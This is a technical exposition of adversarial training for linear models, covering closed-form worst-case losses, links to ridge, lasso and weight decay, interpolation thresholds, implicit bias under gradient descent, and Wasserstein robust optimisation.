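Adversarial training gives the opponent a separate budget for every example. In linear regression, example $i$ has the residual $r_i=y_i-x_i^\top\beta$, and the opponent may add any $\delta_i$ with $\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon$ to its input. With $m$ examples the training problem is

$$\min_\beta\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y_i-(x_i+\delta_i)^\top\beta\big)^2.$$

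Stacking the $\delta_i$ as rows of a matrix $\Delta$ turns this into the worst-case matrix problem with a limit on each row. For least squares, no penalty that depends only on $\beta$ reproduces that worst case. The worst case still has a simple formula, because the worst perturbation of each example is easy to find.

### The closed form for regression

The perturbation changes the residual from $r_i$ to $r_i-\delta_i^\top\beta$. By the definition of the dual norm, $\delta_i^\top\beta$ can take any value between $-\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$ and $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$. The opponent chooses whichever end moves the residual further from zero, which gives

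$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\big(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big)^2.$$

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) starts its analysis from this formula. The formula no longer contains the inner maximum and is convex in $\beta$, so a standard solver finds the best weights without computing any attacks.

When each example has its own $\ell_2$ limit, the worst $\delta_i$ is $-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(r_i)\,\beta/\|\beta\|_2$, which is the same vector for every example apart from its sign. The matrix $\Delta$ therefore has rank one again. Under a Frobenius limit, the worst perturbations are larger for examples with larger residuals, whereas here they all have the same length.

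Expanding the square separates the effect of the attack into two penalties:

$$\frac1m\sum_i r_i^2\;+\;2\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\cdot\frac1m\sum_i|r_i|\;+\;\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2.$$

For two examples with residuals 3 and 4, $\|\beta\|_*=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the total worst-case loss is $4.5^2+5.5^2=50.5$. The squared error contributes 25, the norm penalty weighted by the absolute residuals contributes 21, and the squared-norm penalty, $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2$ for each example, contributes 4.5. The squared-norm penalty alone would miss most of the increase in loss, and an even larger share at smaller radii, because it shrinks with $\varepsilon^2$ while the weighted norm penalty shrinks with $\varepsilon$.

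If the norm is Euclidean, the vector of perturbed residuals has length $\sqrt{50.5}\approx7.11$. If an opponent could divide the same total budget, a Frobenius norm of 0.71, freely between the examples, the length could reach 7.12, so the two kinds of limit hardly differ for these residuals.

The closed form also leads back to ridge regression. For positive $a$ and $b$, $(a+b)^2$ is the smallest value of $a^2/\eta+b^2/(1-\eta)$ over $\eta$ between 0 and 1, and the best $\eta$ is $a/(a+b)$. Applying this to each example gives, for the $\ell_2$ norm,

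$$\big(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_2\big)^2=\min_{0<\eta_i<1}\;\frac{r_i^2}{\eta_i}+\frac{\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_2^2}{1-\eta_i}.$$

With the $\eta_i$ fixed, the problem is a ridge regression in which example $i$ has weight $1/\eta_i$. One can therefore alternate between solving this regression and updating the $\eta_i$. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) solves its adversarial regressions this way because each ridge step has a fast exact solution.

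The best weight for example $i$ is $1+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_2/|r_i|$. In the numerical example, it is 1.5 for the residual of 3 and about 1.38 for the residual of 4. Compared with ordinary least squares, adversarial training emphasises examples that the model already fits well. The weight grows without limit as a residual approaches zero, so practical solvers add a small constant to the denominator. This growth also suggests that adversarial training can fit some examples exactly even while penalising $\beta$, which ridge regression never does.

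### An exact fit that suddenly becomes zero

Suppose there is one example, with $x=1$ and $y=1$, and one weight $\beta$. For $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the worst-case absolute error is

$$(1-\beta)+\varepsilon\beta=1-(1-\varepsilon)\beta.$$

This is a straight line. If $\varepsilon<1$, it slopes downwards, and since the error rises beyond $\beta=1$, the best choice is $\beta=1$. If $\varepsilon>1$, it slopes upwards and the best choice is $\beta=0$. If $\varepsilon=1$, it is flat, and every $\beta$ from 0 to 1 is equally good. Ridge regression instead minimises $(1-\beta)^2+\lambda\beta^2$, which gives $\beta=1/(1+\lambda)$.

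| Radius ε | Adversarial training | Ridge with λ = ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 |

Setting $\lambda=\varepsilon^2$ keeps the last term of the expansion and drops the middle one, $2\varepsilon|\beta||r|$. The dropped term has a kink where the residual is zero, which holds the solution at an exact fit. The jump at a radius of 1 also makes sense because an opponent with a larger radius can change the sign of the input, making it useless for prediction. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, used this one-example argument to explain the abrupt transitions they saw in larger problems.

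When there are more weights than examples, many $\beta$ usually fit all the data exactly. The worst-case loss for any of these is $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2$, so the best of them is the minimum-norm interpolator, the exact fit with the smallest dual norm. Ribeiro and colleagues proved in 2023 that, when the rows of $X$ are linearly independent, this interpolator solves the adversarial problem if and only if the radius is at most some threshold.

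A comparison of costs gives the threshold. Suppose we tolerate a small residual $r_i$ on example $i$. To first order, the middle term of the expansion rises by $2\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*|r_i|/m$. In return we can use smaller weights. If each unit of residual lets the norm fall by $\alpha_i$, the last term falls by $2\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*\alpha_i|r_i|$. The exchange is worthwhile only when $\varepsilon\alpha_i>1/m$, so the exact fit survives up to

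$$\bar\varepsilon=\frac{1}{m\max_i|\alpha_i|}.$$

The $\alpha_i$ come from the dual of the minimum-norm problem. The dual is a companion optimisation problem whose solution measures how sensitive the minimum norm is to each target.

For example, take inputs $(2,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, let both targets be 2, and bound the perturbations in $\ell_2$ norm. The minimum-norm interpolator is $(1,2,0)$. The second example has the smaller input and the larger weight, so allowing an error there reduces the norm the most, by about 0.89 per unit of residual. The threshold is therefore $1/(2\times0.89)\approx0.56$. Doubling both targets would double the weights but leave the threshold unchanged.

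The other threshold applies to any number of weights and examples. Zero weights are optimal exactly when

$$\varepsilon\ge\frac{\|X^\top y\|}{\|y\|_1},$$

where the norm in the numerator is the one that limits the perturbation. In the example this is $4.47/4\approx1.12$. Between 0.56 and 1.12 the weights are neither an exact fit nor zero. With a single example the two thresholds coincide, which is why the one-weight solution jumps directly from 1 to 0.

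The same behaviour appears in simulations with 60 examples and 200 features. As the radius shrinks, the training error under adversarial training drops abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold, whereas ridge regression and the lasso approach an exact fit only as their penalty weights approach zero. In 2022 Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar drop when they predicted a trait of wheat plants from 16,000 genetic markers, using 252 wheat lines for training.

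An exact fit sometimes overfits. With 1,000 markers, the lasso and $\ell_\infty$-adversarial training, each at its best setting, predicted new wheat lines much better than the minimum-$\ell_1$-norm interpolator did. The gap largely disappeared as the number of markers grew.

It is tempting to treat the threshold radius as a measure of how robust an interpolator is. In the simulations the threshold rises with the number of features, and Ribeiro and colleagues connect this to robustness on new data. They bound how much an attack of radius $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$ can raise the root-mean-square test error by

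$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{test}}}{\bar\varepsilon}\times\sqrt{\text{worst-case training loss at }\bar\varepsilon}.$$

The interpolator's residuals are zero, so the square root equals $\bar\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$ and the threshold cancels. The bound is then $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}\|\beta\|_*$, the largest change in a prediction that the attack can cause. Small weights therefore give the guarantee, whatever the threshold. The norm must also match the attack, because a small $\ell_2$ norm guarantees much less against an $\ell_\infty$ attack when there are many features.

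### Why the solutions look like the lasso and ridge regression

Most classical datasets have more examples than features, and no choice of weights fits every example. Adversarial training may still fit a single example exactly. In the earlier regression with inputs 1 and 0 and targets 4 and 3, a weight of 4 fits the first target exactly, and the weight stays at 4 for radii up to 1/8. It then declines, reaching zero at a radius of 4/7.

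Ribeiro and colleagues used a well-known diabetes dataset in both of their papers. It has ten measurements, such as age, body mass index and blood pressure, for each of 442 patients, and the target is a score for the disease's progression a year later. They plotted the ten fitted coefficients against the radius and against the penalty weights of the lasso and ridge regression. The curves for $\ell_\infty$-adversarial training and the lasso were almost indistinguishable, and both methods set coefficients to exactly zero. Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ limit resembled ridge regression until the radius reached about 0.3, when all ten coefficients dropped to zero together, whereas ridge coefficients only decay towards zero.

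The way the data enter the regression explains why the resemblance is so close. The scores are positive, the features average zero, and the model has no intercept. If the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target, every residual is positive. Then

$$\frac1m\sum_i|r_i|=\frac1m\sum_i\big(y_i-x_i^\top\beta\big)=\bar y,$$

where $\bar y$ is the average target, because the predictions average zero. The worst-case loss becomes

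$$\frac1m\sum_ir_i^2+2\varepsilon\bar y\|\beta\|_*+\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2.$$

The penalty depends only on $\|\beta\|_*$. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, this is the $\ell_1$ norm, so the solution is a lasso solution for some penalty weight. For an $\ell_2$ attack, the solution is a ridge solution, except that the unsquared norm in the middle term can make all the weights zero at a finite attack radius.

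Positive targets without an intercept are a special case, and with an intercept the residuals would have mixed signs. Ribeiro and colleagues show that the solutions still agree approximately when the features have zero mean and symmetric distributions. Otherwise, the average absolute residual changes with $\beta$, and the solution path can differ from the lasso or ridge path.

### Setting the radius without knowing the noise

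A radius can be easier to choose than a lasso penalty. Suppose the targets follow $y=X\beta^\star+u$, where $\beta^\star$ holds the true weights and $u$ is noise. A standard result for the lasso, with the squared error averaged over the $m$ examples, bounds its prediction error when

$$\lambda>\frac{3\|X^\top u\|_\infty}{m}.$$

If the noise doubles, so must $\lambda$, and the user therefore needs to know the noise level. For $\ell_\infty$-adversarial training, the corresponding condition that Ribeiro and colleagues proved is

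$$\varepsilon>\frac{3\|X^\top u\|_\infty}{\|u\|_1}.$$

Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required radius stays the same. The square-root lasso has the same property.

The middle term in the expansion of the loss is a lasso penalty whose weight is $2\varepsilon$ times the average absolute residual. Noisier targets produce larger residuals, so they increase this weight even when $\varepsilon$ is fixed.

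With 1,000 examples and 1,000 independent features, each equal to 1 or −1, the condition requires a radius of about 0.4, whether the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 or 10. That is a large perturbation for features of size 1, and in practice one would probably choose a smaller multiple. On the wheat data, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the unknown $u$ with random normal numbers and set the radius in proportion to the resulting ratio. Their predictions were about as good as those of a lasso with its weight tuned by five-fold cross-validation.

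The guarantee concerns prediction error at the unperturbed training inputs. It does not ensure that the chosen radius matches what an attacker could do. Someone who knows the attacker's budget could set the training radius equal to it, but that may not be the best choice. In their simulations, the training radius that gave the lowest error under attack was not always the radius of the attack.

For large samples, the guarantee also excludes radii that lead to an exact fit. The bound shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, but an interpolator reproduces all the noise, so its prediction error at the training inputs stays equal to the noise variance.

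### An adaptive ridge penalty during training

*Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) follows the weights throughout training, not just the final solution. It studies $\ell_2$-adversarial least squares with Gaussian inputs and many features, trained by SGD, using a new example at each step.

Let $s$ be the root-mean-square residual. For Gaussian data the average absolute residual is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,s$, or about $0.8s$. Substituting this into the expansion and differentiating gives a gradient of the same form as in ridge regression, but with a learning rate and a penalty weight that change as training proceeds:

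$$\gamma_{\text{eff}}=\gamma\Big(1+0.8\,\varepsilon\frac{\|\beta\|_2}{s}\Big),\qquad
\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\varepsilon^2+0.8\,\varepsilon\,s/\|\beta\|_2}{1+0.8\,\varepsilon\,\|\beta\|_2/s}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate that the user sets. Both quantities depend on the ratio of the size of the residuals to the size of the weights.

| Ratio $s/\|\beta\|_2$ at ε = 0.5 | Learning rate relative to γ | Ridge weight |
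|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.04 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 4.99 | 0.06 |

The ridge penalty is strong when the model's error is large relative to the size of its weights. As the fit improves, the penalty weakens and the effective learning rate rises. SGD on a ridge problem with these two schedules follows almost the same path as SGD on the adversarial problem. The average steps are identical, and the random parts differ only in one coefficient, which is $1/2$ for one problem and $1/\pi$ for the other.

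If the ratio settles at a limit, so does the ridge weight, and SGD converges to the ridge solution with that weight,

$$\beta_\infty=(K+\lambda_\infty I)^{-1}K\beta^\star,$$

where $K$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The limiting weight depends on the ratio and the ratio depends on the solution, so the two must satisfy a fixed-point equation. Sabelli assumes that the ratio converges and supports the assumption with simulations.

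For noiseless targets, uncorrelated inputs with unit variance and a very small learning rate, training also has two thresholds. It recovers $\beta^\star$ exactly for radii up to $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ and gives zero weights from $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$. At a radius of 1 the ridge weight is 1, so each learned weight is half its true value. Noise in the targets would remove the lower threshold, because the residuals could then never all be zero.

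These radii do not grow with the number of features $d$, although a typical input has length $\sqrt d$. With 784 features, a typical input has length about 28, yet a perturbation of length 1.25 is enough to make zero weights the best choice. Such small perturbations are enough because they all point along $\beta$, a direction in which a typical input has a component of only about 1.

Real training uses a learning rate that isn't vanishingly small. If the rate is constant and the ratio converges, SGD ends with a positive error and nonzero weights, even where the exact minimiser has zero error or zero weights. Sabelli also shows that no constant learning rate guarantees that every step moves closer to the minimiser, whereas a small enough constant rate does for ordinary noiseless least squares.

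### Logistic regression with a smaller margin

For classification, let the label $y$ be 1 or −1 and call $y\,w^\top x$ the margin. It is positive when the model classifies the input correctly. An intercept would change nothing below, so it is left out. Logistic regression minimises $\log(1+e^{-y w^\top x})$, which falls as the margin grows, so the opponent simply makes the margin as small as possible. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can reduce it by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, and the worst-case loss is

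$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_*}\big).$$

In the classifier with $w=(3,-4)$, the "yes" input $(1,0.5)$ has a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.1 reduces the margin to 0.3 and raises the loss to 0.55. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that substituting the reduced margin into the loss gives the loss under attack for every convex loss that decreases with the margin.

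Goodfellow and colleagues derived the $\ell_\infty$ version in 2014 and compared it with $\ell_1$ weight decay, which adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the loss. (Their printed formula also multiplies the penalty by $y$, which would favour large weights for one of the two classes. The formula above has the correct sign.) Both methods penalise the $\ell_1$ norm, but adversarial training puts the penalty inside the logarithm. Its gradient therefore pulls each nonzero weight towards zero with a strength of $\varepsilon$ times the probability that the model gives to the wrong class on the attacked input.

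| Margin after the attack | Probability of the wrong class | Pull towards zero at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The penalty shrinks on examples that the model classifies confidently even under attack, whereas the strength of weight decay does not depend on the margins. The probability of the wrong class plays a similar role here to the absolute residual in regression.

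Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do. The overestimate is larger with more than two classes, because weight decay treats each class's score as if it could be perturbed separately, while a single perturbation usually cannot push all the scores in their worst directions at once.

### Error rates with adversarial training and with weight decay

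Their logistic model, trained in the ordinary way to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, got 1.6% of clean test images wrong and 99% of images that FGSM had altered with $\varepsilon=0.25$. (Pixel values run from 0 to 1.)

They did not report weight decay on that model. They compared it with adversarial training on a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, using all ten digits. Adversarial training with $\varepsilon=0.25$ worked well, but an $\ell_1$ penalty of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training data. Smaller penalties allowed it to train but brought no benefit. The values 0.25 and 0.0025 measure different things, so their sizes can't be compared directly. In a logistic model that gives the wrong class an average probability of 1%, adversarial training at 0.25 pushes the weights towards zero about as strongly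 as a fixed penalty of 0.0025.

Adversarial training reduced the maxout network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also reduced the error on clean images, from 0.94% to 0.84% for a network of the original size and from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% for a larger one. The training loss was the average of the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked images.

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) ran the missing comparison in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, using the 3-versus-7 task and the same attack radius of 0.25.

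| Training of the logistic model | Clean error | Error under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from Goodfellow and colleagues | 1.6% | 99% |
| $\ell_2$ weight decay, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| $\ell_1$ weight decay, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| FGSM training, ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

Weight decay helped far more than one would expect from the maxout trial. The two penalties also ranked in the order expected from the dual norms, since the $\ell_1$ norm controls the damage from an $\ell_\infty$ attack. Adversarial training still had the lowest error under the attack it was trained on, with about the same loss of accuracy on clean images.

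Galloway and colleagues nevertheless prefer $\ell_2$ weight decay. The model trained on FGSM images relied on a few pixels with large weights, and setting a small number of pixels by hand reduced its accuracy to chance. A small $\ell_1$ norm can coexist with a few large weights, and an attacker who may change a few pixels drastically will target those. The model with $\ell_2$ weight decay was reasonably robust to both attacks. This is a good reason not to judge a model by one attack, but it does not make weight decay the better defence against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker.

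They also explain why weight decay helps at all, given that shrinking every weight by the same factor leaves each decision unchanged. Let $d_i$ be the distance from example $i$ to the decision boundary, negative if the model misclassifies the example. The margin is $\|w\|_2d_i$, so the loss without an attack is $\log(1+e^{-\|w\|_2d_i})$, and under an $\ell_2$ attack it is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-\|w\|_2(d_i-\varepsilon)}\big).$$

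Adversarial training subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every example's distance to the boundary. Weight decay shrinks $\|w\|_2$, which stretches the loss as a function of that distance. With enough weight decay, the loss curve is almost straight over the whole dataset, so all the examples have nearly the same influence on the weights, including those far from the boundary. The weights then point roughly from the average image of a 7 towards the average image of a 3, which is a fairly robust direction.

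The two groups disagree about whether the adversarial penalty fades. Galloway and colleagues found that at $\varepsilon=0.25$ it did not. At the start of training the model had low confidence on most images, so the penalty was nearly at full strength. This shrank the weights, which reduced the model's confidence and kept the penalty active. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned that the penalty might not fade if the model underfits.

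Whether the penalty can fade depends on the data and the radius. If some $w$ gives every training example a positive margin after the attack, scaling up $w$ drives both the loss and the penalty's effect towards zero. If every $w$ leaves some example with a negative margin, larger weights eventually increase the loss, so the weights stay finite and the penalty stays active. The digit task at radius 0.25 very probably belongs to the second case, because the FGSM-trained model still misclassified 29% of the attacked test images.

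### Where the weights point when the data are separable

When some $w$ classifies every attacked training example correctly, the loss has no minimum. It keeps falling as the weights grow, and the direction in which they grow determines the classifier. The optimiser's tendency to favour one solution among many, without any term in the loss causing it to, is called implicit bias.

Ordinary logistic regression also favours robust classifiers when trained with gradient descent. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) summarises known results showing that the direction of the weights converges to the one that maximises the smallest Euclidean distance between a training example and the decision boundary. Among linear classifiers, this one tolerates the largest $\ell_2$ perturbation of every training example, even though the training objective includes neither perturbations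 nor a penalty.

For $\ell_\infty$-adversarial training, Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, proved that gradient descent converges to the direction that solves

$$\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\;\min_i\;\big(y_i\,w^\top x_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big).$$

The $\ell_1$ norm comes from the attack and the $\ell_2$ norm from gradient descent. The result holds for any constant step size, whereas an earlier proof by Li and colleagues (2020) required step sizes exponentially small in the square root of the number of features.

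Feng and Paudice give a dataset small enough to compare ordinary and adversarial training by hand. It has two examples, $(0.5,0.25)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$, both with the label 1, and the perturbation radius is 0.25. Ordinary training converges to the direction $(0.89,0.45)$, which uses both features. Adversarial training converges to $(1,0)$, which uses only the first. The attack can reduce the second feature of the first example from 0.25 to zero, so weight on that feature does not help classify that example, which is the harder of the two. For much the same reason, the lasso drops a feature when an allowed error could erase its relevance.

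Training against an $\ell_2$ attack would not change the direction of $w$, as long as the attacked data remain separable. When $\|w\|_2=1$, the attack subtracts the same $\varepsilon$ from every margin whatever the direction of $w$, so the best direction is the one that ordinary training finds. In the limit of long training, $\ell_2$-adversarial training therefore makes a linear classifier no more robust than ordinary training does.

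Convergence to the limiting direction is extremely slow. After $t$ steps, the distance from it is at most of order $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, and Feng and Paudice show that their small dataset attains this rate. By that formula, the distance on their dataset is still about 0.19 after a million steps. After a realistic amount of training, a model's direction may therefore differ noticeably from the limit.

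The adversarial loss can also fail to approach zero. For any number of steps and any radius between 0 and 2, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset with a single example on which the loss stays above a fixed positive constant throughout training, whatever the step size. The example has one large feature and a very large number of features smaller than the radius. The weights on the small features should be zero, but the kink in the $\ell_1$ norm makes them jump back and forth across zero, and their combined error outweighs the progress on the large feature. The dataset is artificial, since the number of small features grows with the fourth power of the number of steps. Still, ordinary logistic regression with a suitable step size does not fail this way on separable data of comparable margin.

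The optimiser also changes the limit. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, ordinary training with Adam leads to the Euclidean direction if the small constant that stabilises Adam's divisions stays fixed. Without that constant, Adam maximises the margin relative to the largest weight, which by duality favours robustness to $\ell_1$ perturbations rather than to the $\ell_\infty$ perturbations that FGSM produces.

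## One perturbation budget shared across the data

Adversarial training gives the opponent a separate budget for each example. The opponent could instead have one budget $c$ for the whole training set and divide it freely among the examples. The Frobenius limit on the data matrix is such a budget, and for least squares it gave an exact penalty, whereas separate limits did not. A shared budget has a similar effect in classification.

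### The hinge loss with a shared budget

A support vector machine is a linear classifier, with weights $w$ and intercept $b$, that minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of its weights. Example $i$ has the margin $y_i(w^\top x_i+b)$, and its hinge loss is $\max(0,\,1-\text{margin})$. The loss is zero for margins of 1 or more and rises by one for each unit that the margin falls below 1.

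Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, considered training data that no linear classifier can separate into the two classes. They proved that for such data, and for every $w$ and $b$,

$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_i\max\!\big(0,\,1-y_i(w^\top(x_i+\delta_i)+b)\big)=\sum_i\max\!\big(0,\,1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\big)+c\|w\|_*.$$

Moving example $i$ by $\delta_i$ lowers its margin by at most $\|\delta_i\|\|w\|_*$, and the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls, so a total budget of $c$ raises the total loss by at most $c\|w\|_*$. To attain this bound, the opponent needs one example whose loss is already positive, so that any further fall in its margin raises the loss by the same amount. The opponent then uses the whole budget on that example.

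Only the second half uses non-separability, which guarantees that for any weights, at least one example is on the wrong side of the boundary and so has a positive loss.

Suppose that $c=0.6$ and $\|w\|_*=2$, so spending the whole budget on one example lowers its margin by 1.2.

| Margin | Loss | Loss after a move of 0.6 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
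| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A shared budget of 0.6 adds 1.2 to the total loss. If every example has its own budget of 0.6, the three examples that already incur a loss add 3.6, and the example with a margin of 2 adds another 0.2. The increase under separate budgets depends on the margins, so no penalty on $w$ alone can match it. As in logistic regression, the norm goes inside the loss, which becomes $\max(0,\,1-\text{margin}+\varepsilon\|w\|_*)$.

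Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too conservative. To cover every perturbation allowed by a shared budget of $c$, each of the $m$ examples needs its own budget of $c$. The opponent can then move the data by $mc$ in total, which can multiply the penalty by $m$. They think this explains why ordinary regularised classifiers often outperform classifiers trained with separate budgets when the disturbance is random noise.

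But the extra caution comes from the larger total budget. An opponent with a shared budget of $m\varepsilon$ can always make the same perturbations as $m$ opponents with $\varepsilon$ each, and can sometimes do more harm. For the five examples in the table, a shared budget of 3 adds 6.0 to the loss, while five separate budgets of 0.6 add 3.8. The hinge loss plus $m\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ is therefore an upper bound on the loss under separate attacks of radius $\varepsilon$, even for separable data.

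The penalty is the same whether the opponent may spread the budget over many examples or alter only one. The hinge loss is convex, so dividing the budget never does more damage than using all of it on the best target. The theorem also allows other shapes for the limit on a single example. If that limit is an ellipsoid stretched along the noisy features, the penalty weighs those features more heavily.

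For separable data, the equality can fail. Suppose every margin is at least 3 and $\|w\|_*$ is still 2. The opponent can lower one margin to 1.8, which causes no loss, but the penalised objective is 1.2. The robust objective is therefore zero for every classifier that the budget cannot hurt, while the penalised objective is still lower for those with smaller weights.

Most support vector machines penalise $\|w\|_2^2$ instead of $\|w\|_2$. Both penalties give the same set of solutions as their weights vary, but only the weight $c$ on the unsquared norm equals the size of a disturbance. Xu and colleagues use this to choose $c$ without cross-validation. If the total disturbance is uncertain, averaging the worst-case loss over its possible values replaces $c$ with its mean, because the penalty is linear in $c$. They also suggest splitting the training data into halves and treating one half as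 a disturbed copy of the other, to estimate the size and directions of the disturbance.

### Robustness as an explanation of generalisation

Xu and colleagues make a bolder claim in their abstract, that their analysis amounts to "establishing robustness as the reason regularized SVMs generalize well". (SVM stands for support vector machine.) Their argument treats the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set. Pair each test example with a training example that has the same label and lies within a distance $c$, using each training example only once. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the test examples find no partner, then

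$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\gamma+c\|w\|_2+\frac1m\sum_i\max\!\big(0,\,1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\big).$$

The bound uses only the first half of the theorem's proof, so it also holds for separable data. For any fixed $c$, $\gamma$ tends to zero as the sample grows. If $c$ also shrinks slowly enough, the classifier is consistent, meaning that with a sufficiently rich set of features its error approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve. The argument does not require measuring the complexity of the class of classifiers, although learning theory usually explains the benefit of a penalty through such a measure.

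The pairing step needs a very large number of training examples in high dimensions. The proof divides the input space into cells small enough that any two points in a cell are within $c$ of each other. With ten features between 0 and 1 and $c=0.5$, that takes $7^{10}$, or about 280 million, cells for each label. The proof's inequality then requires more than 300 billion training examples to guarantee that 90% of the test examples can be paired with training examples. Support vector machines work with far fewer examples, so this bound cannot explain their success in practice.

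A kernel $k(x,x')$ is an inner product between features $\Phi(x)$ and $\Phi(x')$ that the machine never computes explicitly. With a kernel, the norm penalty protects against disturbances of the features, so it helps only if nearby inputs have nearby features, which is true of most common kernels. Xu and colleagues consider an exception, a kernel that equals 1 when two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise, so that any two different inputs are equally far apart in feature space. The trained machine gives the same answer for every new input, and its test error stays at 50% whatever the penalty weight.

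Xu and colleagues take this failure as support for their view, since the machine is not robust to changes in its actual inputs. The failure fits their view, but it shows only that robustness in feature space is not enough. Their proof shows that robustness to changes in the inputs, together with a slowly vanishing penalty, is sufficient for consistency, so calling robustness "the reason" for consistency overstates the result. Researchers had already proved these machines consistent using their algorithmic stability, and most of the steps in the new proof come from an earlier one.

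### Moving a distribution

A dataset of $m$ examples is also a probability distribution $P_m$ that puts weight $1/m$ on each example. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest cost of moving the probability in one so that it becomes the other. For order $p$,

$$W_p(Q,P)=\Big(\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,\|z-z'\|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the plans for moving $P$ to $Q$. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the highest expected loss over a set of distributions, here all $Q$ with $W_p(Q,P_m)\le\rho$.

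The order determines how the examples share the budget. Order 1 limits the average distance moved, and order 2 limits the root-mean-square distance. At order infinity, no probability mass may move further than $\rho$, so each example has its own budget and the problem is ordinary adversarial training.

For finite orders, the opponent can also split an example and move only part of its weight. With a single example at a margin of 3, $\|w\|_*=2$ and an order-1 budget of 0.6, moving the whole example by 0.6 leaves a margin of 1.8 and a hinge loss of zero. Moving a tenth of its weight by 6 gives that tenth a loss of 10, so the expected loss is 1.0. Moving a hundredth by 60 gives an expected loss of 1.18. As the fraction shrinks, the expected loss approaches 1.2, which equals $\rho\|w\|_*$.

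Splitting therefore removes the need for non-separable data. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, proved that for a linear model and a convex loss $L$ with Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{lip}(L)$, the steepest slope the loss can have, the worst case at order 1 is

$$\frac1m\sum_iL_i+\rho\,\mathrm{lip}(L)\,\|w\|_*,$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The formula assumes that the opponent can move inputs anywhere but cannot change the targets or labels. It covers the hinge and logistic losses, the absolute error, and the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones.

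In logistic regression, an order-1 Wasserstein budget puts the norm outside the logarithm, so the penalty never fades as it does with separate budgets. For the classifier with $w=(3,-4)$, a Wasserstein budget of 0.1 raises the expected loss from 0.31 to 1.01, compared with 0.55 under a separate $\ell_\infty$ budget of the same size. The fixed $\ell_1$ penalty, which overestimates the damage when each example has its own budget, is therefore exactly the damage when an opponent can concentrate the same average budget on a tiny part of the data.

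Such an opponent is often unrealistic. A pixel value, for example, cannot change from 0.5 to 60. If the inputs must stay in a known range, the formula is only an upper bound. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that for piecewise linear losses, such as the hinge loss, the exact problem is still a convex programme of manageable size.

They also consider it untenable in most applications to assume that the labels are exact. They instead let the opponent move a regression target, with each unit of movement using a finite amount $\kappa$ of the budget. The penalty then becomes $\rho\,\mathrm{lip}(L)\max(\|w\|_*,1/\kappa)$, because the opponent puts the whole budget into whichever of the inputs or targets raises the loss more per unit. The penalty therefore does not shrink weights with a dual norm below $1/\kappa$. In classification, flipping a label uses $\kappa$ of the budget, and the robust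 problem remains convex but no longer has the form of a loss plus a norm.

When the opponent can only move whole examples, the same penalty is exact if, for every $w$, the loss has its steepest slope at some training example. The logistic loss never meets this condition because its slope is steepest only at infinity. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues state that no efficient method is known for computing the worst case when the condition fails. However, a simple method exists for a linear model with a convex loss and unrestricted inputs. Because the loss is convex, the opponent can achieve the worst case by using the whole budget on one example, so one can try each example in turn and take the largest result.

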